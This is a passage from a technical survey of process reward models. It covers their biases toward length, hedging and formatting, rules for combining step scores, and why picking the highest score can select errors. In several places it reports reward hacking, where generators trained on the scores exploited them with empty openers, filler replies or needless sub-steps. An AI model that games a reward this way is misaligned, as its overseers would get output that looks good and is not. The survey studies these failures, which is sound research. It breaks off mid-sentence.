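Hedging had a larger effect than length for most of these models. Fein's team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers on four benchmarks. The reward models then ranked the correct answer above an incorrect, unhedged one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. They also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. Since long reasoning traces contain more hedging, a classifier that penalises hedging would appear to penalise length even if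 length itself had no effect on its scores.

The reverse edit, adding confidence, affected PRMs less. Shihab and colleagues added words such as "Clearly" and "By definition" to the start of every step. Scores rose by more than 10% for 13.9% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and for fewer with the other four PRMs, and the scores' correlation with correctness hardly changed. Rearranging steps that didn't depend on one another had a larger effect, raising scores by more than 10% for about 30% of solutions with Skywork's PRM and 33% with Math-Shepherd. However, annotators judged 11.3% of the rearrangements they checked to be faulty, and the team then left those out.

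Reward scores also tend to vary with which language model's style an answer resembles. Fein's team measured how likely each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. This complicates every rescoring test above, because when DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama expands a solution, the new text is longer and also takes on that model's style, and either change may affect the score.

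Some pipelines use a general language model as the judge instead of a trained classifier. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five such judges on 50 pairs of chat answers. In each pair, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. Verbosity bias was measured as the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance, but the gap between Llama and Claude is too large for that.

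When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the full version 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognise useful length. Formatting affected them more than padding did. Four of the five strongly favoured answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. In a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time. The effect may be smaller in a search over reasoning, because these were chat answers, whereas reasoning traces from a single generator will usually share one format.

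A judge that is too strict when grading reasoning steps could penalise long solutions without responding to length itself, because every extra step gives it another chance to reject correct work. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K and compared the grades with the human labels. The model was too strict by about 8 percentage points overall, about 15 on steps that carry out a computation and about 12 on steps that check earlier work. It also tended to under-rate steps more towards the end of a solution.

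### Training a generator on the score

Rescoring tests measure how edits chosen by a researcher change a classifier's score. Tiwari and colleagues also used an optimiser to find whatever raised the score. They trained a small generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. PRM scores were the only reward. The training method, GRPO, samples several solutions to a problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

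The average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork's PRM rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the generator learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%, or roughly one problem in a set of thirty.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team took the trained generator's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.641 before rephrasing and 0.472 after it. The generator's solutions from before training averaged 0.246. So training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that:

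$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}\approx 0.43.$$

The remaining 57% is not a measure of better reasoning, because rephrasing changes words and sentences but keeps a solution's overall structure. An impressive-looking layout with many technical steps would therefore remain, and the accuracy figures suggest that much of the 57% came from such features. The 43% is also somewhat uncertain, because rephrasing slightly lowers scores even for ordinary solutions. In the earlier test, that drop was only 0.02 for the larger Skywork PRM, so it is unlikely to account for much of the 0.169.

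Training on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B failed faster and in the opposite direction. Within 100 training steps, the score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The generator answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence is acceptable as a step because it contains no error. Because the team used the lowest step score as the score of the solution, a solution made of one harmless step beat any real attempt that included a doubtful step. The fault lies less in how the PRM scored the sentence than in treating the absence of errors as a correct answer.

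### How a classifier can pass one test and fail the other

Every edit in a rescoring test turns one full solution into another, so the test could not have produced the empty sentence or shown that it would score 1.0. A generator in training has no such restriction and can drift towards any text.

Averages can also hide rare weaknesses. If one solution in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 0.5 to the score, the phrase raises the average over a test set by 0.0005, which no one would notice. But if training doubles the phrase's frequency every ten updates, nearly every solution will contain it after about a hundred updates. An average change of −0.01 therefore describes the typical effect of one kind of edit, and doesn't limit how much the most favourable wording could raise the score. Consistent with this, Tiwari's team deliberately attacked the PRMs and could sometimes sharply raise the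 scores of flawed solutions, especially with the smaller Skywork model.

That difference in size matters when comparing the two kinds of test. The Skywork PRM whose scores were unaffected by wordiness had 7 billion parameters, while the one whose score the generator exploited had 1.5 billion. The larger one might have been harder to exploit. Only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the same model in both kinds of test, and its failure in training involved empty content rather than padding.

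The choice of generator and problems made failure likely. Suppose a small generator solves an AIME problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight solutions. All eight are wrong 92% of the time, and in those groups training can only push the generator towards whichever wrong solution scores highest. A stronger generator would produce correct solutions more often, and a good PRM might then favour them over the stylish wrong ones. The experiment can't show how often that would happen.

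AIME problems are probably also too hard for the PRMs themselves. Zheng and colleagues report results on ProcessBench, where a PRM has to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM scored 59.0 out of 100 on solutions to GSM8K problems, 48.0 on MATH and about 19 on each of two sets of olympiad-level problems. When a PRM can barely detect errors, the correctness of a solution does little to offset any effect of style on the score it gives.

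Training on a PRM can go better on easier material. Zheng's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a different PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM, and tested it on MATH-500. The generator became more accurate and wrote shorter solutions when trained on scores corrected for length than on the raw scores. This suggests that the raw scores had encouraged unnecessary length, although they had not made the generator write nonsense.

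Search puts less optimisation pressure on the score than training does, because it doesn't change the generator. Best-of-n can return an empty opening sentence only if the generator writes one and then stops, which an ordinary generator rarely does. Step-level search is more vulnerable, because a promise to solve the problem step by step is a normal first step, and a PRM that scores it close to 1 can rank it above a first step that attempts some mathematics.

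## How combining step scores makes length count

The aggregation rule, which combines a PRM's step scores into one score for a solution, can make length matter even if the step scores themselves don't depend on length. With averaging, as shown earlier, harmless restatements can raise the score of a flawed solution. Other rules have different effects, and some favour short solutions.

### What another step does to the score

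Let a solution have $n$ steps with scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ between 0 and 1. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to subjects beyond mathematics, combines the step scores by taking the minimum, the mean or the last score. Other work also uses the product, the sum and the maximum. The table applies all six rules to solutions in which every step scores 0.98.

| Rule | Formula | 10 steps | 30 steps | Effect of one more step with score $r$ |
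|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_i r_i$ | 0.82 | 0.55 | Shrinks by a factor of $r$ |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | 0.98 | 0.98 | Falls if $r$ is a new low |
| Mean | $\bar r=\frac1n\sum_i r_i$ | 0.98 | 0.98 | Moves by $(r-\bar r)/(n+1)$ |
| Sum | $\sum_i r_i$ | 9.8 | 29.4 | Rises by $r$ |
| Maximum | $\max_i r_i$ | 0.98 | 0.98 | Rises if $r$ is a new high |
| Last step | $r_n$ | 0.98 | 0.98 | Becomes $r$ |

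The PRM in this example has no length bias, but the product strongly favours the shorter solution, and the sum is three times as large for the longer one. Either effect can outweigh a real difference in quality. A five-step solution with four steps at 0.98 and a doubtful one at 0.60 has a product of 0.553, higher than the 0.545 for thirty steps at 0.98. Twenty steps at 0.50 have a sum of 10, higher than the 9.8 for ten steps at 0.98.

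Step scores between 0 and 1 are positive, so adding them favours long solutions. Multiplying them ranks solutions in the same order as adding their logarithms, which are negative, so it favours short ones.

Averaging over the steps removes this effect. The sum becomes the mean, and the product becomes the geometric mean, $(\prod_i r_i)^{1/n}$. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which studies PRMs for problems with images, compared five rules in best-of-8 and found the geometric mean best or nearly best throughout.

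But dividing by the number of steps also lets easy steps dilute an error, even with the geometric mean. If one step scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.98, the geometric mean rises from 0.73 for ten steps to 0.89 for thirty. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a generator learned to exploit averaging during training. Its reward was 40% the average correctness of the steps and 60% a verdict on the whole solution. The generator began splitting simple operations into needless sub-steps, and its reward kept rising, but it ended up less accurate than generators trained with any of the other rewards in the comparison.

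### Noise in the minimum and maximum

The minimum and maximum stay the same at every length in the table only because all the scores are equal. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives each correct step a low score 2% of the time, independently of the other steps. The chance that a correct solution with $n$ steps has no such error is $0.98^n$, which is 82% for ten steps and 55% for thirty, so nearly half of the correct thirty-step solutions would have a low minimum.

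The maximum step score, by contrast, tends to rise with length. If each step of a wrong solution has an independent 10% chance of a very high score, 65% of ten-step wrong solutions and 96% of thirty-step ones will contain at least one such score. The maximum is therefore little help in distinguishing correct long solutions from wrong ones.

Real step scores are not independent, because the PRM's score for a step also depends on the earlier steps, and one confusing passage can lower several scores in a row. This dependence slows both drifts. If all the steps of a solution shared one score, the number of steps would have no effect on either rule.

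### Where one step ends

All of these effects depend on the number of steps, which depends partly on formatting. The kennel problem takes four calculations. If a solution puts each calculation on its own line and every line scores 0.98, the product is 0.92 and the sum is 3.92. If it puts all four in one paragraph that scores 0.98, the product and the sum are both 0.98.

A perfectly calibrated PRM would avoid this problem when step scores are multiplied. If each calculation had a 2% chance of being wrong, the PRM would score the paragraph, which contains four calculations, at about 0.92 (0.98⁴). Real PRMs may instead give a high score to any step that looks sound, whatever its size.

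Zhang and colleagues split solutions into steps at blank lines, as do Cinquin and colleagues. In their survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues warn that splitting mechanically can lower the score of valid reasoning when a cut falls at an awkward point. They add that the field has no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends.

*PRPO* (2026) splits a solution at the $k$ largest spikes in the generator's uncertainty about its next token, keeping the cuts at least a set distance apart. This is meant to handle text without explicit step markers, but a fixed $k$ would also give nearly all solutions the same number of segments, so the product and the sum could no longer favour a solution for its step count. Longer solutions would still have longer segments, so any bias in how the PRM scores long steps would remain.

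### What a step score has to mean

Longer solutions sometimes should score lower, because they have more steps that could be wrong. If each step score is the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. The penalty for length becomes a bias when the step scores are too low. If steps that score 0.98 are really correct 99.9% of the time, a thirty-step solution has a 97% chance of being free of errors, but the product of its scores is only 0.55.

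Taking the minimum ranks solutions by their lowest-scoring step, because one error can invalidate a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum for this reason, even though the mean did slightly better in its tests. The mean lets good steps offset an error. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) sets out the case for the maximum, which is that one decisive step may be all a solution needs. That argument is weak when a later error can still make the answer wrong, and the maximum did poorly in the bidirectional model's tests.

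This reasoning does not apply to a value model, whose step scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. Zhang and colleagues argue against multiplying these estimates, because the estimates depend on one another, and against taking their minimum. They recommend using the last score, which already takes the whole solution into account.

The problem can be large even when the value model is exact. Suppose again that each remaining step succeeds 95% of the time and that the generator never recovers from an error. In a correct solution of $n$ steps, the value after step $i$ is $0.95^{\,n-i}$, so the product of all the values is $0.95^{\,n(n-1)/2}$. That is 0.10 for ten steps and about 0.0000000002 for thirty. The minimum value is 0.63 for ten steps and 0.23 for thirty. The last score is correctly 1 for both, since both solutions are correct.

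Some experiments fit this account. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that the last step's score worked better than the minimum or the product for its classifier, which was trained on soft labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score did poorly for PRMs trained on the human labels in PRM800K and much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels. Tiwari and colleagues followed the same principle, using the last score for Skywork's PRMs, which estimate the chance of success, and the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which detects the first error.

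The full results from Zhang and colleagues are more mixed. They tested six PRMs that estimate the chance of success, using best-of-8 on seven benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the last score gave the highest average accuracy for three of the six PRMs. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the product was best for all six. Much of the product's lead came from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU STEM. With Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, for example, selecting by the product gave the right answer on 76.3% of that benchmark's questions, compared with 66.7% for the last score.

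The minimum and last-score rules also agree more often than their formulas suggest. For four of the PRMs that Zhang's team examined, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so both rules give those solutions the same score.

Some PRMs output scores that are not probabilities and can be negative. Multiplying these scores makes no sense, since two bad steps at −2 and −3 would give +6. In its tests, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that output probabilities and the minimum for the others.

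### Six rules on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues mainly studied tree search, but they also compared all six rules in best-of-8. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them. The p-values below are for the difference in accuracy between each rule and the last-step rule across the 23 problem sets. The final column gives the correlation between a solution's combined score and its correctness.

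| Rule | Mean accuracy | p-value against last step | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 72.7% | – | 0.557 |
| Minimum | 72.2% | 0.711 | 0.575 |
| Mean | 72.1% | 0.444 | 0.550 |
| Product | 72.0% | 0.408 | 0.533 |
| Maximum | 68.8% | below 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Sum | 67.6% | below 0.001 | 0.024 |

Only the maximum and the sum differ significantly from the last-step rule. The test didn't compare these two with each other, so the p-values don't show whether the sum is worse than the maximum. Both had lower average accuracy than majority voting, which reached 71.4% without a PRM.

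The sum of the step scores has almost no correlation with correctness, although the average of the same scores has a correlation of 0.55. This is probably because wrong solutions tend to have lower step scores but more steps, and the two effects cancel in the sum. Using the sum reduced accuracy most where the choice of solution mattered. On one set of Chinese university entrance questions, choosing solutions by the sum gave 56.1% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for choosing by the last step's score. On GSM8K, where most of the candidates were probably correct, the sum gave 96.1% and the last score 96.4%.

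The product did about as well as the minimum and the mean, perhaps because the solutions were short, averaging 9.7 steps. If each step scores 0.98, going from ten steps to twelve lowers the product by 4%, but the same proportional increase from 100 steps to 120 lowers it by a third. The product's good result therefore may not carry over to reasoning traces with hundreds of steps.

The order of the top four rules is also unsettled. Zhang and colleagues tested the same PRM with the same generator and got 67.6% for the product, 67.1% for the minimum and 66.1% for the last score. On the six benchmarks the two studies share, the product beat the last score every time in Zhang's results, but in Cinquin's it lost on four and tied on two. The ranking seems to depend on details such as how the generator samples its solutions.

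### Likelihood as a step score

A search can also score steps without a PRM, by asking how probable a larger language model finds them. The log-probability of a step is a sum of negative numbers, one per token, so it favours short steps for the same reason that the product does. The usual correction is to divide by the number of tokens:

$$\ell=\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_m}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the step and $p_j$ is the probability that the larger model gives to the step's $j$-th token, given all the text before it.

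Chegini and Feizi (2026) found in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* that this correction doesn't remove the effect of length. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and Minerva Math, and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to score the first two steps of each. On all three benchmarks, longer steps had a higher average probability per token.

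One possible explanation is that the start of a step, which determines what the step does, is hard to predict, and the rest is easier. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.1 and each later one 0.95. The normalised score, converted back to a probability, is then 0.61 for a five-token step and 0.85 for a twenty-token step. But the study's plots combine steps from different problems, so longer steps may also have had more predictable content.

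Chegini and Feizi avoid the problem by cutting the text every $L$ tokens, usually 20, regardless of where a step ends. A small model writes several candidate chunks, a larger model scores them, and the search keeps the best one and continues from it. The candidates all have the same length, so length can't affect their ranking, except when a solution ends before its chunk reaches $L$ tokens. Cutting in the middle of a sentence does no harm here because likelihood is defined for every token, whereas a PRM is meant to score complete steps.

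In the version that also subtracts the small model's own log-probability, solutions to GSM8K problems averaged 173 tokens, compared with 311 for a search guided by a 72-billion-parameter PRM over natural steps. Accuracy was almost the same, at 85.7% and 86.0%. The difference in length fell to 5% on AIME problems. The two searches use different scorers and also divide solutions differently, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the difference comes from fixed-length chunks.

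The researchers also used normalised likelihood to choose among complete solutions. On MATH, accuracy fell from 55.8% with eight candidates to 52.6% with 32, while majority voting improved from 56.6% to 63.0%. They attribute the fall to choosing too late to prevent errors. But complete solutions differ in length, so the length bias they found in single steps may have contributed.

### Sums and minimums in training

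The choice between a sum and a minimum also matters when step scores are used to train a generator. Credit assignment is the problem of determining how much credit each step deserves for what follows. The standard method credits step $t$ with the discounted sum of rewards from that step on, $\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i$, where $\gamma \le 1$ is the discount factor. With little or no discounting, this sum can grow with the number of steps.

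Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose crediting each step with the minimum instead. If step $w$ has the lowest reward in the solution, every step up to $w$ receives $r_w$, and later steps receive nothing. The credit then stays within the range of a single reward, however long the solution is. It also matches best-of-n searches that rank solutions by their lowest step score. In practice, they replace each reward with

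$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i,$$

and sum as usual. When $T$ is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest reward.

One of their examples shows how summing step scores misleads training. A solution opened with three planning steps, which the PRM scored highly, and then made a mistake in the calculation, which got negative scores. Summing made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, so the generator could learn to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum instead made every step less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong one.

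With the sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training was stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on checked final answers. The 49.3% and 48.3% averages come from the best saved version of each model, so they exclude any later decline.

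Training compares each solution with a baseline computed from other solutions to the same problem, and this reintroduced a length bias. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward for every step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the generator learned to write the whole solution as one very long step. They fixed this by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum allowed length, which is the same for every solution.

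Taking the minimum step score only delayed exploitation of the PRM. At about step 270, the generator began writing replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, so these replies scored highly, like the empty opening sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. Adding checked final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

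## Why choosing the highest score also selects errors

A search that picks the highest-scoring of many traces favours good traces, but it also favours traces that the classifier happens to overrate. This happens with any imperfect score, even one with no bias towards length or style.

### Noise in the winning score

Suppose each trace has a true quality $q$ and the classifier gives it a score $s=q+e$, where $e$ is random noise unrelated to quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the average quality of traces with a given score. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, it is

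$$E[q\mid s]=\bar q+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,(s-\bar q-\bar e),$$

where $\bar q$ and $\bar e$ are the averages of quality and noise. The formula also holds approximately for noise that isn't normal, as long as it stays within a narrow range.

If quality and noise both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the fraction is one half, so on average half of a high score is noise. The best of 16 traces has an average score of about 2.5, but its average quality is only 1.25. The same thing happens in auctions, where the highest of several honest estimates is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse.

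The chosen trace's average quality still rises with the number of samples. The highest-scoring of 1,000 traces has an average score of about 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3, so the score overstates quality by more than before. More noise slows the improvement without reversing it. If the noise has a variance of 9, only a tenth of a high score reflects quality, and the highest-scoring of 16 traces has an average quality of about 0.56.

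### When the best wrong candidate catches up

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that noise can make a wider search harmful. They analyse one round of selection in beam search, with a pool of $n$ candidates. One candidate is correct and has quality $\mu_c$, while the other $n-1$ are wrong and share a lower quality, $\mu_w$. The quality gap is $\Delta=\mu_c-\mu_w$, and every score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

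The correct candidate has an average score of $\mu_c$, because it gets only one draw of the noise. The wrong candidates get $n-1$ draws, and the search compares the correct candidate with the luckiest of them. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives the average score of the best wrong candidate in a large pool as roughly

$$\mu_w+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}.$$

This average catches up with $\mu_c$ when $\Delta=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. Solving for $n$ gives the paper's limit on the size of a useful pool:

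$$\hat n=1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit is very sensitive to the classifier's quality. Halving the noise, so that $\Delta/\sigma$ goes from 1.5 to 3, raises the limit from 4 candidates to 91. In the paper's version of beam search, a beam of $k$ partial solutions produces $k^2$ candidates per round, so a limit of 91 allows a beam of nine.

Dalal and colleagues predict that search will reduce accuracy once the pool is larger than this limit. As a check, the table gives the calculated probability that the correct candidate has the highest score in a pool of about that size.

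| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Limit $\hat n$ | Pool size used | Highest score is correct | Random draw is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 8 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 91.0 | 91 | 69% | 1.1% |

At the limit, choosing by score is still far better than choosing at random. If the best wrong candidate and the correct one had the same average score, the correct one would win about half the time, even against 90 rivals. It wins more often than that in the table because the square-root formula overestimates the average maximum in small pools. The formula gives 1.97 for the best of seven standard normal draws, but the true average is 1.35. With exact averages, the crossing point for $\Delta/\sigma=2$ would be a pool of about 28 rather than 8.

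Choosing the highest score is still more accurate than a random draw past the limit. With $\Delta/\sigma=1$ and 100 candidates, the highest score belongs to the correct one about 8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random draw. Accuracy falls from 76% with two candidates to 8% with 100 because the model includes only one correct candidate, so every added candidate is wrong.

The paper's theorem doesn't establish a decline either. It puts an upper bound on the chance of choosing a wrong candidate:

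$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice})\le\left(1+\frac{\Delta_{\text{eff}}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{eff}}$ is the gap that remains after subtracting the wrong candidates' advantage from having more draws. For eight candidates and $\Delta/\sigma=2$, with the exact average for that advantage, the bound is 83%, while the true chance of a wrong choice is 29%. When $\Delta_{\text{eff}}$ reaches zero, the bound is 100%, which is true of any probability, and past that point the theorem doesn't apply. The paper itself describes the bound as pessimistic, partly because a beam of $k$ partial solutions loses the correct one only if at least $k$ wrong ones outscore it. The limit is therefore better read as the point where this guarantee runs out than as the best size for a pool.

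### Why this kind of noise does not lower accuracy

In best-of-n, new samples can be correct as well as wrong. Suppose each candidate is independently correct with probability $p$, and let $g_c(s)$ and $g_w(s)$ be the distributions of scores for correct and wrong candidates. The chance that a candidate with score $s$ is correct is then

$$\eta(s)=\frac{p\,g_c(s)}{p\,g_c(s)+(1-p)\,g_w(s)}.$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* calls $\eta(s)$, the probability that an answer with score $s is correct, the local precision. If the top score in a pool is $s$, the search is right with probability $\eta(s)$, so its accuracy is the average of $\eta$ over the top scores that the pool might produce.

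With equal normal noise,

$$\frac{g_c(s)}{g_w(s)}=\exp\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2}\Big(s-\frac{\mu_c+\mu_w}{2}\Big)\right),$$

which increases with $s$ whenever $\Delta$ is positive. A higher score therefore always means a higher chance of being correct. Adding a candidate can raise the top score or leave it alone, but can't lower it, so accuracy never falls as $n$ grows.

For a poor classifier with $\Delta/\sigma=1$ and a generator that is right 10% of the time, Dalal's limit would be two candidates. Yet accuracy keeps rising beyond that, to 29% with 10 candidates, 52% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. Since 100 candidates almost always include several correct ones, an accuracy of 52% shows that noise makes the search inefficient, but it doesn't make extra candidates harmful.

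In some of Dalal and colleagues' beam searches, accuracy fell below that of a single sample. Equal, independent noise can't explain this if correct steps score even slightly higher on average, so the errors in the scores must have had some other structure.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that as $n$ grows, accuracy approaches the local precision at the very top of the score range. Whether a search eventually goes wrong therefore depends on the few traces with the highest scores, which barely affect a classifier's average performance.

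### Errors that take over at the top

Rare, very large errors can produce a decline even when they are unrelated to quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a very large error than from good quality and a moderate error.

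Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a search accepting only outputs that score above a threshold can become no better than random choice as the threshold rises. This happens if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, because the average quality of the accepted outputs then returns to the average for all outputs. If the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

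Suppose that quality and ordinary noise each have a variance of 1, but one trace in 1,000 sets off a huge error. These errors vary so much in size that, if a pool contains any, the trace with the largest one wins regardless of its quality. The chosen trace's quality then averages 0 in pools that contain a huge error. Overall, it averages 1.23 with 16 samples, 1.60 with 100 and 0.84 with 1,000. With 10,000 samples, the pool almost certainly contains a huge error, so the average is close to 0.

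Converting scores to probabilities between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this problem for best-of-n. The conversion limits how large an error in the score can be, but it keeps the traces in the same order, and best-of-n uses only that order.

There is little evidence so far that classifiers have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. The team also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but the Llama model would practically never write the ones they found. These tests measured total scores rather than errors, and neither reward model was a PRM.

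Light-tailed errors can also cause a decline if they depend on quality. In an example from the same paper, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 get noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no noise. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, because noise can raise only their scores. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to 0.

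Something similar could happen if a classifier scores wrong traces less consistently than correct ones. Suppose half of all traces are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the scores of wrong traces average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A trace that scores 1.3 has an 80% chance of being correct, but a trace that scores 3 has only a 6% chance. With enough samples, the search will nearly always return a wrong trace, even though correct traces score higher on average.

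### When length adds to the score

A bias towards length can have the same effect. In the following invented example, a generator writes traces of three lengths for one problem. Medium-length traces are the most accurate, and very long ones are rare and usually wrong.

| Length | Share of traces | Correct | Points for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Medium | 45% | 60% | 1 |
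| Very long | 5% | 5% | 2 |

The classifier can partly recognise good reasoning. It approves 90% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones. Approval adds 3 points to a trace's score, and length adds between 0 points for a short trace and 2 for a very long one, so any approved trace scores higher than any unapproved one.

On this problem the classifier has an AUROC of 0.86. Its preference for length helps over most of the range, since 87% of approved medium traces are correct, compared with 75% of approved short ones. But among approved very long traces, which make up 1.2% of all traces and have the highest possible score, just 19% are correct. The next table shows how best-of-n performs when it breaks ties at random.

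| Samples | Average top score | Chosen trace is very long | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.14 | 5% | 47% |
| 4 | 3.71 | 6% | 78% |
| 8 | 4.02 | 9% | 80% |
| 16 | 4.17 | 17% | 75% |
| 64 | 4.53 | 53% | 51% |
| 256 | 4.95 | 95% | 22% |

The score rises with each row of the table, while accuracy peaks at around eight samples and then falls below that of a single sample. Without the length bonus, accuracy would level off at about 80%. The bonus contains no random noise, so averaging repeated runs of the classifier would not remove it.

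The number of samples at which accuracy falls depends on how rare the misleading traces are. A pool of 60 would have about an even chance of containing an approved very long trace. If such traces were ten times rarer, a pool of about 600 would have the same chance. A test with a small $n$ can therefore miss the problem.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed a classification of Goodhart effects in 2018, and Gao and colleagues apply its four forms to reward models.

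Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the score, as in the first example of this section. Choosing the highest score partly favours traces that the scorer overrated by chance, so the chosen trace is worse than its score suggests. Under the conditions of Gao's formula, true quality still rises with the score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unusual outputs for which the score no longer tracks quality. In one of Gao's examples, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher, but past some length not seen in training, extra text stops helping. In the length example above, very long traces are actually worse. Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually declined in their experiments, and they think extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible.

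In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality only because something else affects both. For instance, informative answers may be both longer and better, but choosing a longer answer doesn't make it more informative. With reasoning traces, problem difficulty can make short traces look better even when length makes no difference within a problem, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to behave much like noise, with quality rising less than the score.

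Adversarial Goodhart requires a generator that manipulates the score. Gao's team didn't expect it because they judged their models too weak for such strategies. It also seems unlikely in ordinary best-of-n, where the generator doesn't receive the scores or change in response to them. It could be more likely if the generator had already been trained against the same classifier.

These forms can occur together. For example, a length bias may start as a causal mistake in the training data and do little harm among traces of ordinary length, then become an extremal failure when a large search finds very long ones.

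### A theorem about rising and falling accuracy

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to establish which patterns are possible as a search gets stronger. They replace each proxy score with its rank $u$ among the generator's outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank. The winner of best-of-n has the density $nu^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. If outputs of rank $u$ have an average true reward $r(u)$, the average true reward of the winner is

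$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

Their theorem covers any search with a single setting $\theta$ for its strength, such as $n$. It has three conditions:

- For any two settings, the ratio of the density at the stronger setting to the density at the weaker one increases with rank.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to $\theta$ is continuous and increases with rank.
- The true reward is bounded and never negative.

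Best-of-n meets the first two conditions because the ratio for $n_2>n_1$ is proportional to $u^{n_2-n_1}$ and the derivative is $1/n+\ln u$. Correctness, scored as 0 or 1, meets the third.

According to the theorem, as the search gets stronger, true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall ("reward hacking" in the paper), a fall followed by a rise ("reward grokking"), and steady decline.

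As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose that traces are correct if their rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then

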